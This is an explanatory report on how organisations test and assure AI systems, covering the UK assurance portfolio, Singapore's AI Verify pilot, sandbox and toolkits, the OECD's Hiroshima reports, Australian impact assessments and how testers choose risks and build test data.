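# How organisations test and assure AI systems, and what their own reports establish

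## What AI testing and assurance are, and who publishes accounts of them

AI assurance is the work of measuring how an AI system behaves, judging the measurements against stated criteria and telling other people the result, so that they have grounds for confidence in the system. The term comes from accountancy and was used in cyber security and quality management before it was applied to AI. Hospitals, banks, airports and government agencies now use AI products in settings where wrong answers have consequences, and some of them publish accounts of how they, or a firm they worked with, tested those products. The main collections belong to the UK government, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Most of the accounts come from organisations that took part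 in the work they describe.

### Testing, assurance, audit and certification

People use "testing" and "assurance" loosely, and an example helps to distinguish them. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, created an application that summarises medical reports. After a colonoscopy, the application reads the free-text report on the examination and the laboratory report on any tissue the doctor removed. It extracts eight facts, including the number and size of polyps, and writes a structured summary with a follow-up recommendation. The recommendation has to match the US Multi-Society Task Force's guidelines on when to examine a patient again. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital wanted to be able to use the summaries at scale without a person checking each one. An error that the automatic checks missed could then affect a patient's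 care.

Testing means running the system on inputs and measuring its outputs. SoftServe, a digital consulting company, tested an application on about 100 anonymised past reports for which human experts had set the correct answers. It compared the application's facts and recommendations with the experts'. The work took the hospital and SoftServe about 30 hours.

Assurance is wider than testing. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides it into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and SoftServe's scores cover only the measuring. If the application gave the right recommendation for 95 reports out of 100, somebody would still need a criterion for deciding whether that is good enough for patients. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a web page of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists regulation, standards, ethical guidelines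 and an organisation's own values as possible criteria. These differ a good deal in force, since a company that judges a product by its own values decides for itself what the product must achieve.

The last step is communicating the results. At Changi, the hospital and SoftServe published the method and some lessons but kept the scores confidential. A reader outside the hospital can therefore learn how to test a medical summariser, but has little reason to be confident in Changi's.

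The UK guidance also ties assurance to shared technical standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that standards for AI systems, and for the firms that assure them, are still developing. By the government's own test, some of what is now called assurance is therefore closer to advice.

An audit reviews an organisation or system against rules or for a specific concern. A compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows its internal policies, outside regulations and the law. At the hospital, a compliance auditor might ask whether staff removed patients' names before sharing the reports, and who approved the tool for use. A bias audit looks for unfair differences in a system's data or results, such as more errors in the summaries for one group of patients than for another. Finding those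 errors means running the application and counting them, which is testing. Because audits and testing overlap, readers need to check whether an audit involved running the system or only reviewing documents.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person has been tested against objective standards and has met them. To certify the summariser, such a body would need a standard for clinical summaries that sets a pass mark. Product certification differs from accreditation, which recognises that a testing firm is competent but does not establish that any system it tested is safe. Certificates are rare in this field. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK.

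### The model and the application

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to write in response to instructions. The same model can draft emails, translate or summarise a medical report, and it may give different answers to the same input. Changi's summariser uses a version of Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, that has had additional training.

The application is the whole product that people use. In the UK guidance's example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that uses it. At Changi, the report text goes into PAIR, a software platform from the Singapore government team Open Government Products. The system prompt, a standing set of instructions, specifies which facts the model should extract and which guidelines it should follow. Claude then writes the summary. Testing Claude alone therefore covers only one of these layers.

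Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a set of documents for passages relevant to the question and the LLM writes its answer from them. The organisation can therefore use its own documents as the source of facts, but if the search returns the wrong passage, even a very good model will answer from the wrong material. The hospital's summariser does not use RAG because the reports already contain everything it needs to summarise.

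In its main report on the Singapore pilot, the AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why testing the model is not enough, which it calls context and complexity. Context affects what counts as a failure. A made-up detail that is a nuisance from a staff helpdesk may be intolerable in a hospital. An off-the-shelf quality score may weight every claim in a source report equally, but a wrong polyp count can make a colonoscopy summary worthless however good the rest is. Anthropic could test Claude's general summarising for a long time without learning that the polyp count matters so much.

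Complexity concerns the number of places where something can go wrong. SoftServe found an example at Changi, where the application sometimes recommended the right follow-up despite extracting a fact incorrectly, probably because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. A tester who looked only at the recommendation would have passed those summaries. Whether the error mattered depended on how the extracted facts combined with the guideline's rules, and a general test of the model would not test the two together.

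Firms that sell application testing have a commercial interest in this argument. Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX makes it in a quote on the AI Verify Foundation's website, adding that risks in healthcare differ from those in finance. The argument may still be right, and the Changi case supports it reasonably well. Model testing still matters too, and the foundation calls work on model safety necessary but not sufficient.

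### Builders, deployers, testers and regulators

The builder makes the application and the deployer puts it to use. They can be the same organisation, as at Changi, where the hospital built its summariser on a platform and model made by others. Inside testers work for the builder or the deployer. Before SoftServe arrived, the hospital had tried a popular open-source tool that scores summaries, and it wanted to know whether the scores were reliable enough to replace a doctor's judgement. Outside testers belong to a different organisation from both the builder and the deployer. SoftServe was an outside tester, but it worked with reports that the hospital had selected and correct answers that the hospital's team and its experts had prepared.

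Regulators set the rules for their sector and, where the law requires it, check that organisations comply. In the published collections, they mostly have a minor role in testing. Singapore's regulators may observe tests in the programme that followed the pilot, but participants can refuse. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, was a little more involved in its AI Airlock programme for medical AI. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the regulator helped to frame the questions and advised on how to test. The participating companies ran all the tests and did the analysis.

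Many of the firms that supply AI assurance in the UK also build AI. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance goods and services there. The largest group, 225 firms, consisted of AI developers, while only 84 firms specialised in assurance.

### The UK portfolio

The oldest of the three collections is the British Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then part of DSIT, launched on 7 June 2023 after working on it with the trade association techUK. Companies had told the CDEI's researchers that even when they wanted to check their systems, they often did not know what techniques existed or how to apply them. The CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) explains that the portfolio was meant to address this. Any organisation could submit a case study.

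The portfolio opened with fourteen entries, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. The contributors included the chipmaker Nvidia, the oil company Shell, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and Babl AI, a firm that audits hiring software. By mid-2026 it had grown to about 75 entries, based on *Document type*, a page of technical documentation for the government's website.

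Each of the portfolio's 75 entries describes a technique, which may be a technical test, a training scheme or a management procedure, so the total doesn't show how many systems were tested. Judging by their titles, one entry covers a bias audit of testimonials written by an LLM, while others cover products, including a governance platform and a "sandbox". Three of the ten example titles on the documentation page belong to one vendor, FairNow. DSIT states that inclusion in the portfolio does not mean the government endorses the technique or the organisation.

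### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore's collection is smaller and more uniform. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May they had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to use at least one LLM or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be live or in preparation for launch. An outside firm had to test the application, not just the model inside it, and the test had to be technical rather than a check of procedures.

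About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, among them the UK, the US, Germany and Taiwan. Banking, healthcare and technology each had several participants. Fifteen of the 17 applications summarised text, 13 used RAG and 12 extracted data from documents. Only three used an LLM to direct an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools and data.

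Five of the 17 "deployers" were vendors whose clients would use the product. Only 15 of the 16 testing firms tested anything, because Ragas gave expert advice without working directly with a deployer. The foundation describes 16 of the 17 applications as live in production, but seven of those were in a trial version or open only to selected users, so nine were in full use.

Twelve applications served people inside an organisation, mostly specialists such as software engineers, and five served customers or the public. Twelve, not necessarily the same ones, had a human in the loop, meaning that a person can catch a bad output as part of the workflow. Mistakes in this setting tend to do limited harm, as when a bank's relationship manager reads a drafted email before sending it. The pilot's lessons come largely from such cases, so they are less certain to apply to a chatbot that talks to the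 public unattended.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each engagement lasts up to three months, ends in a published case study and carries no regulatory approval. In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation reported 30 applications in total, from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, and presented the latest 13 case studies. The total very probably includes the 17 from the pilot, since 17 and 13 make 30. Three of the 13 deployers were returning participants: Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software vendor Fourtitude.

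The newer applications look riskier than the old ones. Changi came back with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. Another chatbot offers early emotional support to children and young people, and an AI agent takes part in hiring. Some of this shift probably comes from the admission rules. In its guide for applicants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the AI Verify Foundation asks that each case add something new to the organisers' knowledge, and gives agents as an example. That is a sensible way to learn about testing, but it makes the collection a poor sample of AI applications in general, so it can't show how often or how well ordinary deployers test their products.

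### The Hiroshima reports

Each account in the third collection covers a whole organisation. In 2023 the G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then designed a questionnaire for organisations to report how they follow the code, and launched it on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes the questionnaire's seven themes, which include how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. In an answer, a company might state that it attacks its own models to find weaknesses, but it would not normally describe one test of one product step by step, as the Changi case study does.

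The first round brought 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A second version of the questionnaire followed on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 35 of them since the start of October. About fifteen organisations reported under both versions, so the reports come from about 45 organisations. These range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to a preparatory school in Korea. The OECD publishes what they submit without reviewing or verifying it.

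### What the collections are for

The organisers openly state that they want to share methods, which was a main aim of the UK portfolio from the start. Singapore's pilot was also meant to inform future standards for technical testing, lay the foundations of "a viable assurance market", and guide the development of testing software, including the foundation's own open-source toolkit, Moonshot. All three collections aim to encourage the adoption of AI. Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, said at the launch of the second questionnaire that sharing practices "will contribute to the adoption of AI" (OECD, 2026).

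Writing testing standards and improving testing tools both require evidence of what testers did and where they got stuck. Building a market and encouraging adoption are promotional aims, and a favourable account serves them better than a candid one. The British government has published large estimates of the economic value of AI assurance. In 2023 the CDEI suggested that it could be worth nearly £4 billion to the UK economy, based on the size of the cyber security industry. DSIT's 2024 study estimated the existing market at about £1 billion and projected £6.53 billion by 2035. The 2025 roadmap raised the 2035 projection to more than £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to AI adoption are reduced.

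Participants have promotional reasons of their own. The Sandbox guide offers deployers a chance to "showcase" their effort and testers introductions to potential customers. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that some of the first organisations to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire wanted to signal agreement with international norms, while others wanted to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. The organisations also objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty. Their objection has some merit, since a company that expects to be ranked will hide its weaknesses. But if nobody compares the reports, a company loses nothing by publishing a vague one.

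The accounts may still be accurate. The Changi case study includes details that a brochure would leave out, such as the observation that extracting facts one at a time seemed considerably more accurate than extracting them all in a single pass, as the hospital's application did. Keeping the scores private may have made it easier to be candid.

Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques* covered the UK portfolio's launch alongside an earlier and more serious warning about "audit-washing". In a 2022 report, the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, warned that many of the technology industry's audits give false assurance because companies either assess themselves or have outsiders assess them against the company's own goals instead of third-party standards. Singapore's pilot addresses the first problem by requiring outside testers, but the second remains because each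 deployer decided which risks mattered most. How much this weakens a test varies. At Changi, the hospital chose the risks, but the guidelines that defined a correct recommendation came from an American task force with no stake in the product.

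## Toolkits and governance checks

Deployers that choose their own risks and criteria, as those in Singapore's pilot did, can save work by starting from a toolkit, which is a ready-made set of questions, tests and report templates. The material consists of process checks, which are questions about an organisation's procedures that staff answer by pointing to documents, and technical tests, which run the system itself. Singapore's AI Verify has both.

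### AI Verify's checklist

IMDA and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission released a trial version of AI Verify in May 2022 and made it open source in June 2023. It consists of a testing framework, which is essentially a long checklist, and a software toolkit that runs tests and produces a report. The checklist covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and a last one on inclusive growth and social and environmental well-being.

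The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* breaks each principle down into outcomes, the processes that should lead to them and the evidence for each process. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that people who use the system or are affected by it learn its purpose and limits. One process for this is writing an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The person completing the checklist then marks the check "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable". According to the foundation's user guide page *8. Complete Process Checklist*, "Yes" applies only to criteria that the organisation has both implemented and documented. The other two answers should come with a reason.

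Many of the checks show little more than that a document exists. In the full *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the evidence for one check, on telling users about incidents, is a communication plan. A company that has never tried out its plan could honestly tick "Yes". Other checks come closer to testing. For reproducibility, staff run the system several times on the same input and see whether the outputs stay within limits set by the system's owner.

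An update on 29 May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI, meaning systems such as LLMs that produce text, images or other content. One check for these systems covers the labels and disclaimers that tell users they are dealing with AI. The suggested evidence includes interviews and observation to find out what users wrongly believe about the system, which takes much more work than filing a policy.

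The checklist had 85 checks in 2023, and the web version now has 106. Transparency went from 8 checks to 15 and safety from 9 to 17. The toolkit still has 85 checks, according to its current documentation, the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. Companies with generative AI applications can use a separate tool, which covers the process checks and produces its own summary report.

A table by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, maps the framework to its own guidance on generative AI. The foundation has similar mappings for the Hiroshima code of conduct and for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. These mappings help companies that have to follow several frameworks, but they add no evidence about any system.

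### The technical tests

The toolkit's standard report includes technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness. The other eight principles are assessed through the checklist alone. To run a test, the user supplies the model, a dataset and some settings. The software feeds the data to the model and examines the predictions, not the model's inner workings.

The toolkit supports models that work on tables or images. A typical model takes a table of loan applicants and predicts who will default. The documentation lists fairness and explainability methods for tables only, and one robustness method each for tables and images. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* describes all of these as tests for traditional machine learning, so Changi General Hospital could not have used them on its summariser, which writes text.

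Fairness tests compare a model's errors across groups, such as men and women. The toolkit offers eight measures, and the choice between them can decide the result. Suppose a bank tests a model on 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 10 |
| Applicants the model flags as likely to default | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged applicants who would in fact default | 32 | 8 |
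| False discovery rate (share of flagged applicants who would have repaid) | 8 of 40, or 20% | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| False positive rate (share of applicants who would have repaid but get a flag) | 8 of 60, or 13% | 2 of 90, or 2% |

The model has the same false discovery rate for both groups, but its false positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags, is six times as high for group A as for group B. The toolkit includes both measures, and a decision tree guides the user towards a suitable one, but the bank makes the choice.

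Explainability tests estimate how much each input, such as income or age, influences the predictions. SHAP, a popular method, divides a prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The toolkit also has partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input changes, and accumulated local effects, which add up the changes in the prediction over many small steps in an input.

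To test robustness on tabular data, an algorithm alters rows in ways that should change the model's predictions. For images, the software applies corruptions such as blur. The user then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered data.

The AI Verify Foundation also added Veritas, a set of fairness and transparency tests for financial institutions, in April 2025, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

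### What a finished report contains

The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that users first lay out the pages and charts they want in their report, and that this layout determines which tests and checks they have to complete. A company could therefore choose a layout that leaves out inconvenient material. As a safeguard, the foundation provides standard templates and recognises a report as an AI Verify report only if it follows the framework and is unmodified.

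The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a 71-page example of the product's output. It covers an invented company's model for predicting loan defaults, so its figures don't describe a real lender. The summary page shows that the software successfully ran all three tests, which means only that the tests finished, not that the model did well on them. The model was right 50% of the time on the original data, no better than chance, and 26% of the time on the altered data.

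A note below the chart warns that the model may not be robust and suggests ways to improve it. Of the 85 process checks, the company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The report lists what the company failed to do, including testing for bias throughout the system's life. It gives no overall grade, so readers have to decide how much the failures matter.

The sample report's SHAP chart ranks gender fourth and race fifth among eight inputs that influence the loan predictions. A bank's customers would probably want to know why the model used gender and race at all, but the advice beneath the chart is about whether the company should share the factors with stakeholders or group them into less sensitive categories. On fairness, the report gives the differences in error rates between genders and leaves the company to decide whether they are negligible.

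Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information warned in its launch press release, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is completely safe or free from risks or biases. The makers repeated the warning about safety, risks and biases on the OECD's AI website, where they also explained that self-testing lets companies keep their data and models in-house. Confidentiality is a sensible reason for self-testing, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the company for the test data and for honest answers to the checklist. Outside auditors can use AI Verify too, and a report from one of them would deserve more trust.

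### Moonshot and the Starter Kit

In May 2024, the foundation launched Project Moonshot, a separate open-source toolkit for applications built on LLMs. The user links it to a model or application through a connector, a small piece of software that sends prompts and collects the replies. Moonshot then offers benchmarks and red-teaming.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions. One of the AI Verify Foundation's examples is a true-or-false question on whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. (It is a Malay dish.) In Moonshot, a "recipe" combines a dataset of questions and correct answers with a prompt template and a scoring measure, and a "cookbook" is a collection of recipes. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the application misbehave. People can write the attacks themselves or generate them automatically with what the foundation calls "attack modules".

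The tests in the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* vary widely in size. MMLU, a general knowledge test, has 17,487 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, while a set on Singapore has 276. The set on violent crime has 100 prompts, and the one on medical advice has 25. Moonshot can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but for many open-ended answers it uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs.

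Moonshot also lets users build recipes from their own data, so Changi General Hospital could have loaded its 100 past reports and the experts' answers. Preparing those answers would still have been most of the work. The software was still in beta, at version 0.7.6, in early 2026, according to the project's code page, the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023).

Moonshot supplies tests but doesn't tell a deployer which ones to run. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) provides that guidance. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, drawing on the assurance pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. The guidelines are voluntary and concentrate on testing before release. They cover five risks:

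| Risk | What can go wrong | What testers examine in the outputs | Parts they may examine next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The application gives wrong or made-up information | Accuracy in its own field, and how it handles questions outside that field | The RAG search and the documents it returns |
| Bias in decision making | Its recommendations are systematically unfair to some groups | Differences between groups, and whether changing a personal attribute changes the result | The model, system prompt and input filters |
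| Undesirable content | It produces harmful, illegal or policy-violating content | What content appears, how often, and how easily a user can elicit it | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | It reveals sensitive information | What data leaks, how often, and how easily a user can elicit it | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | An attacker's instructions override its safety measures | Resistance to attacks in the user's message and to attacks from other sources, such as a document | Input and output filters, system prompt |

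When testing for undesirable content and data leakage, testers also check whether the application is still helpful. This is useful because an application could avoid leaking data by refusing every request.

The organisation first identifies which risks apply, how much testing they need and what score would be good enough. It then tests the outputs of the whole application before moving to its parts, particularly if the outputs are poor. If a staff chatbot gives the wrong number of days' leave, for example, an output test would catch the mistake, and a test of the search would show whether the chatbot had retrieved an old policy or misread the current one. Finally, the organisation compares the results with the scores it set, decides what to fix and plans further monitoring.

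IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications, so each organisation sets its own. For common situations, it recommends ten "core benchmarks", but in January 2026 six were still in development and only two were available in Moonshot. There are none for bias or data leakage, because IMDA considers both too dependent on the application. The foundation's FAQ page nonetheless presents Moonshot as having core benchmarks for all five risks. The kit describes these gaps more openly, so it is a better source than the FAQ page for anyone relying on the toolkit. Version 1.0 also leaves AI agents to future work.

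### Impact assessments in government

In the public sector, the main process check is the impact assessment, a form that staff complete when they plan to use AI for a particular purpose. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tested a draft form with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. The form had 11 sections, but many users needed only the first three, which covered the AI's purpose, expected benefits and main risks. If they rated every risk low, they could ask an executive to approve the project without completing the rest. If they rated any risk medium or high, they had to complete the other eight sections, which covered how they would deal with the risks and included a legal review.

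The DTA's *Findings and recommendations* reports that close to two-thirds of survey respondents said the form helped them find risks that their existing procedures would have missed. Close to 90% found the guidance helpful and around 70% found the questions clear, but only about half considered the process useful for ensuring responsible use of AI. Some agencies complained that parts of the form duplicated checks they already made, though even large agencies with extensive procedures found some additional risks.

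The risk ratings caused the most trouble, and 43% of responses about difficult sections mentioned them. Staff had to rate each risk after allowing for any safeguards. For a chatbot that might leak personal data, an official would have to judge both the danger of a leak and the quality of a filter, then combine them in one rating. Participants also said that people filling in the form "don't know what they don't know". Someone who has never heard of an attack hidden in a document, for example, is unlikely to list it as a risk, however well the form is designed.

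Legal review was the other main obstacle. Legal teams usually needed at least several weeks, and they wanted a clearer account of what they were supposed to approve. Some agencies would have had to hire outside lawyers.

The pilot was a weak test of the form's harder parts. Most participants chose simple, low-risk uses and stopped after section three, and only a few assessed systems already in operation. The survey was incomplete and measured opinions, so it can't show whether the extra risks people found were serious or whether finding them prevented any harm.

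The form called the "AI assurance framework" during the pilot is now the "AI impact assessment tool". According to the DTA (2025), the new name makes clear that the tool complements existing assurance processes and doesn't replace them. This seems right, since nobody has to run the AI system to complete the form. The DTA also planned to clarify the risk questions, have staff rate risks before taking safeguards into account, let agencies fit the form into their own procedures, and deal with the problems in the legal section. In November 2025, it expected to release the revised tool by the end of the year.

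Australia deals with technical tests in a separate standard. Under the DTA's *Statement 27*, agencies must test whether a system performs correctly by measures they have set in advance. The tests must cover fairness and bias, and a person must check their design. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is also a form of process check. It helps public bodies identify, treat, monitor and report risks throughout a system's life.

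### Whether toolkits produce assurance

A toolkit can justify confidence only if its own measures work. In *Risky Analysis*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed tools that governments and international bodies had published for assessing AI, including Singapore's. They concluded that such tools could create "a false sense of confidence" unless someone evaluated the tools too. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the 18 tools in the review included "faulty fixes". Some of these tools lacked the quality controls that software normally has, and others used a measure in a setting it was not designed for.

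The four-fifths rule is an example of the second problem. In American employment practice, a hiring process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the rule as complex, but software developers have reduced it to a simple calculation and used it to look for unfairness in AI. A ratio of 81% then looks like a pass, even in a field such as medicine, where nobody has shown that 80% is a meaningful boundary.

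Kaye and Dixon also criticised SHAP and a similar method called LIME because people typically use them to explain a single decision, which is a poor guide to how the whole model behaves. AI Verify's sample report combines SHAP values across all predictions, but averages can hide effects on individuals. For example, race could have a small average influence on a lending model and still decide the outcome for a few applicants. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that six of the 18 tools mentioned SHAP or LIME. A guidance document can mention SHAP without depending on it, so this count doesn't show how many assessments went wrong.

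AI Verify has changed since 2023, but only some of the changes relate to these criticisms. SHAP is still in version 2.0, alongside the two methods that describe a model's average behaviour. The four-fifths rule is not among the eight fairness measures in the toolkit's documentation. In the Starter Kit, IMDA gives guidance on what makes a good dataset, measure and scoring method, and warns that public benchmarks vary in quality. This partly provides the quality control that Kaye and Dixon wanted. Most of the other additions, such as Moonshot and the checks for generative AI, extend the toolkits to new systems without showing that the old measures were sound.

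Kaye and Dixon also recommended controls on conflicts of interest. VentureBeat noted that Microsoft, IBM and Google, which build AI systems, had also developed or distributed some of the measuring tools. All three are premier members of the AI Verify Foundation. Their expertise is useful, but their membership is a good reason to have outsiders check the tests, even though it doesn't prove the tests are lenient.

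Even sound measures cover only part of auditing an AI system. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 AI audit tools and interviewed 35 people who did audits or built tools for them. Many tools were for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer were for discovering harms (45 of the 390), communicating results or pressing for changes. Auditors often had to adapt existing tools or build their own, and they struggled to obtain good data.

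A company can run every test in a toolkit on the wrong risk. The Starter Kit partly addresses this by making risk identification its first step and giving deployers five risks to start from. But it can't give a deployer's critics access to the system or make the company act on bad results. Ojewale and colleagues collected their tools before Moonshot's release, mostly from English-language Western sources, so their figures may understate what is available now. More recent work suggests that the gap hasn't closed, however. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University found that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build a system and what results it produces, and that few come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

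The makers of the toolkits reply, reasonably, that common tests make results comparable. Singapore's ministry described AI Verify in 2022 as "a common basis to declare results", and IMDA makes a similar case for public benchmarks in the Starter Kit. Some common basis is certainly needed, because if every tester uses a different test, a buyer can't tell whether one chatbot's 90% is better than another's 80%. In an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners that Ojewale and colleagues cite, 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

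The reply is weaker the more users have to choose for themselves. Two chatbots that answer the same 276 questions about Singapore, with the same scoring, produce comparable results. The results of two banks that use AI Verify may not be comparable, because each bank supplies its own data and may pick a different measure of fairness. IMDA itself considers a common benchmark unsuitable for bias and data leakage. Results are therefore easiest to compare for general knowledge and common safety problems, and hardest for the specific failures that led Singapore to insist on testing applications.

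### The proposed international standard

To make testing methods more uniform, Singapore has proposed an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, for assessing the quality and safety of generative AI systems that take text prompts and reply in text. SmartCitiesWorld reported that the proposal builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit, focuses on benchmarks and red-teaming, and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

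ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is still some way from publication. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025 in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, and IMDA announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems*. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, meaning that a committee had registered the project; publication comes at stage 60. A working group had prepared a draft. The planned document will contain requirements and guidance, including methods for interpreting and documenting results, but its published scope does not mention pass marks.

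## Choosing the risks to test and building the test data

Testers using a toolkit still have to decide which of an application's possible failures to test for, and then find or write inputs that would trigger those failures. Participants in Singapore's pilot spent so long deciding what to test and how that they had little time left to run the tests.

### Two ways to narrow the list of risks

Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". Published lists of generative AI risks are long and change quickly, and the AI Verify Foundation found even technical experts struggled to tell which entries applied to a particular product. Many of the applications also did work that nobody had automated before, so deployers had few past examples of good and bad results.

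Some participants started with a broad risk framework, often one linked to regulations, and rated how much each item mattered for their application. The consultancy PwC and the bank Standard Chartered did this for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. One risk they prioritised was breaking the rules on investment advice. Others set the frameworks aside at first and asked what the deployer and the people affected by the application cared about most. Changi Airport and Fourtitude did this for chatbots that serve the public.

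Rating a full list of risks suits regulated companies because it leaves a record of those they considered and rejected. But it takes longer, and a general framework is unlikely to include a risk as specific as a wrong polyp count. Asking people what they fear identifies such details faster, but the deployer may have to justify its choices afterwards, and people can't name failures they have never heard of. Australian officials had the same trouble with their impact assessment form. The foundation notes that participants sometimes combined the two approaches. That seems safest, since a framework can include risks that the people who know the work have missed.

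A deployer can also use a list of risks that someone else has drawn up. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025) reports that the bank UOB and PwC based their tests of a chatbot partly on areas that the pilot's organisers had suggested. The chatbot was for staff and drew on public documents, so a less thorough selection of risks was probably reasonable.

### What the pilot tested and what it left out

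Testers examined accuracy and robustness in 15 of the 17 applications. They tested nine for compliance with rules specific to their use, and nine for content safety, meaning whether they produced harmful or offensive output. They examined reputation and unfair bias in five applications each, security and the disclosure of private data in three each, and openness towards users in one.

The AI Verify Foundation also charted the risks that deployers considered a high priority but did not test. Counting each application separately, there were 15 of these, compared with 50 risks that deployers did test. Security appears to have had one of the widest gaps, with three applications tested for it and three more whose deployers wanted to test it but did not. Accuracy appears to have been a priority for all 17 applications.

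The foundation says deployers picked a subset of risks to fit the pilot's timetable. The testing firms' specialities probably influenced the choice too. Fourtitude's priorities were accuracy, ease of use, and respect for racial, cultural and religious sensitivities. Its tester, AIDX, sells safety and robustness testing, and tested only the last of these. The pilot therefore produced no evidence on whether Fourtitude's chatbot answers customers' questions correctly, such as questions about a bill.

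The counts also depend heavily on which applications were in the pilot, so they are a poor guide to how serious each risk is in general. Most of the applications summarised text or answered questions from documents, where accuracy is the obvious worry. Unfair bias mattered far more to MIND Interview, whose product screens job candidates, because many countries have laws against discrimination in hiring.

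### Four sources of test data

Once a deployer has chosen which risks to test, the tester needs inputs. The AI Verify Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design* distinguishes four sources. Ten applications in the pilot had simulation tests, nine had data specific to their use, seven had red-teaming and five had standard benchmarks. Many had more than one kind. The summary of the pilot's main report describes use-specific data as the most common source, but the report's chart shows simulation as more common.

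**Standard benchmarks** suit harms that almost any application should avoid. Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, has a chatbot that answers the public's health questions using content from HealthHub, a government website. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant*, AIDX tested it with about 500 benchmark cases on subjects such as mental health, threats and defamation. Although AIDX had adapted these cases to healthcare, it concluded that fixed or universal test sets were inadequate for real applications. A general set of questions can't establish whether a chatbot's advice matches the deployer's pages, and no tester in the pilot used a benchmark to check this.

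**Use-specific data** covers only one application. It can come from past records, as at Changi General Hospital, or a tester can create it. For a multinational insurer's road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI had an LLM write representative questions from the chatbot's source document.

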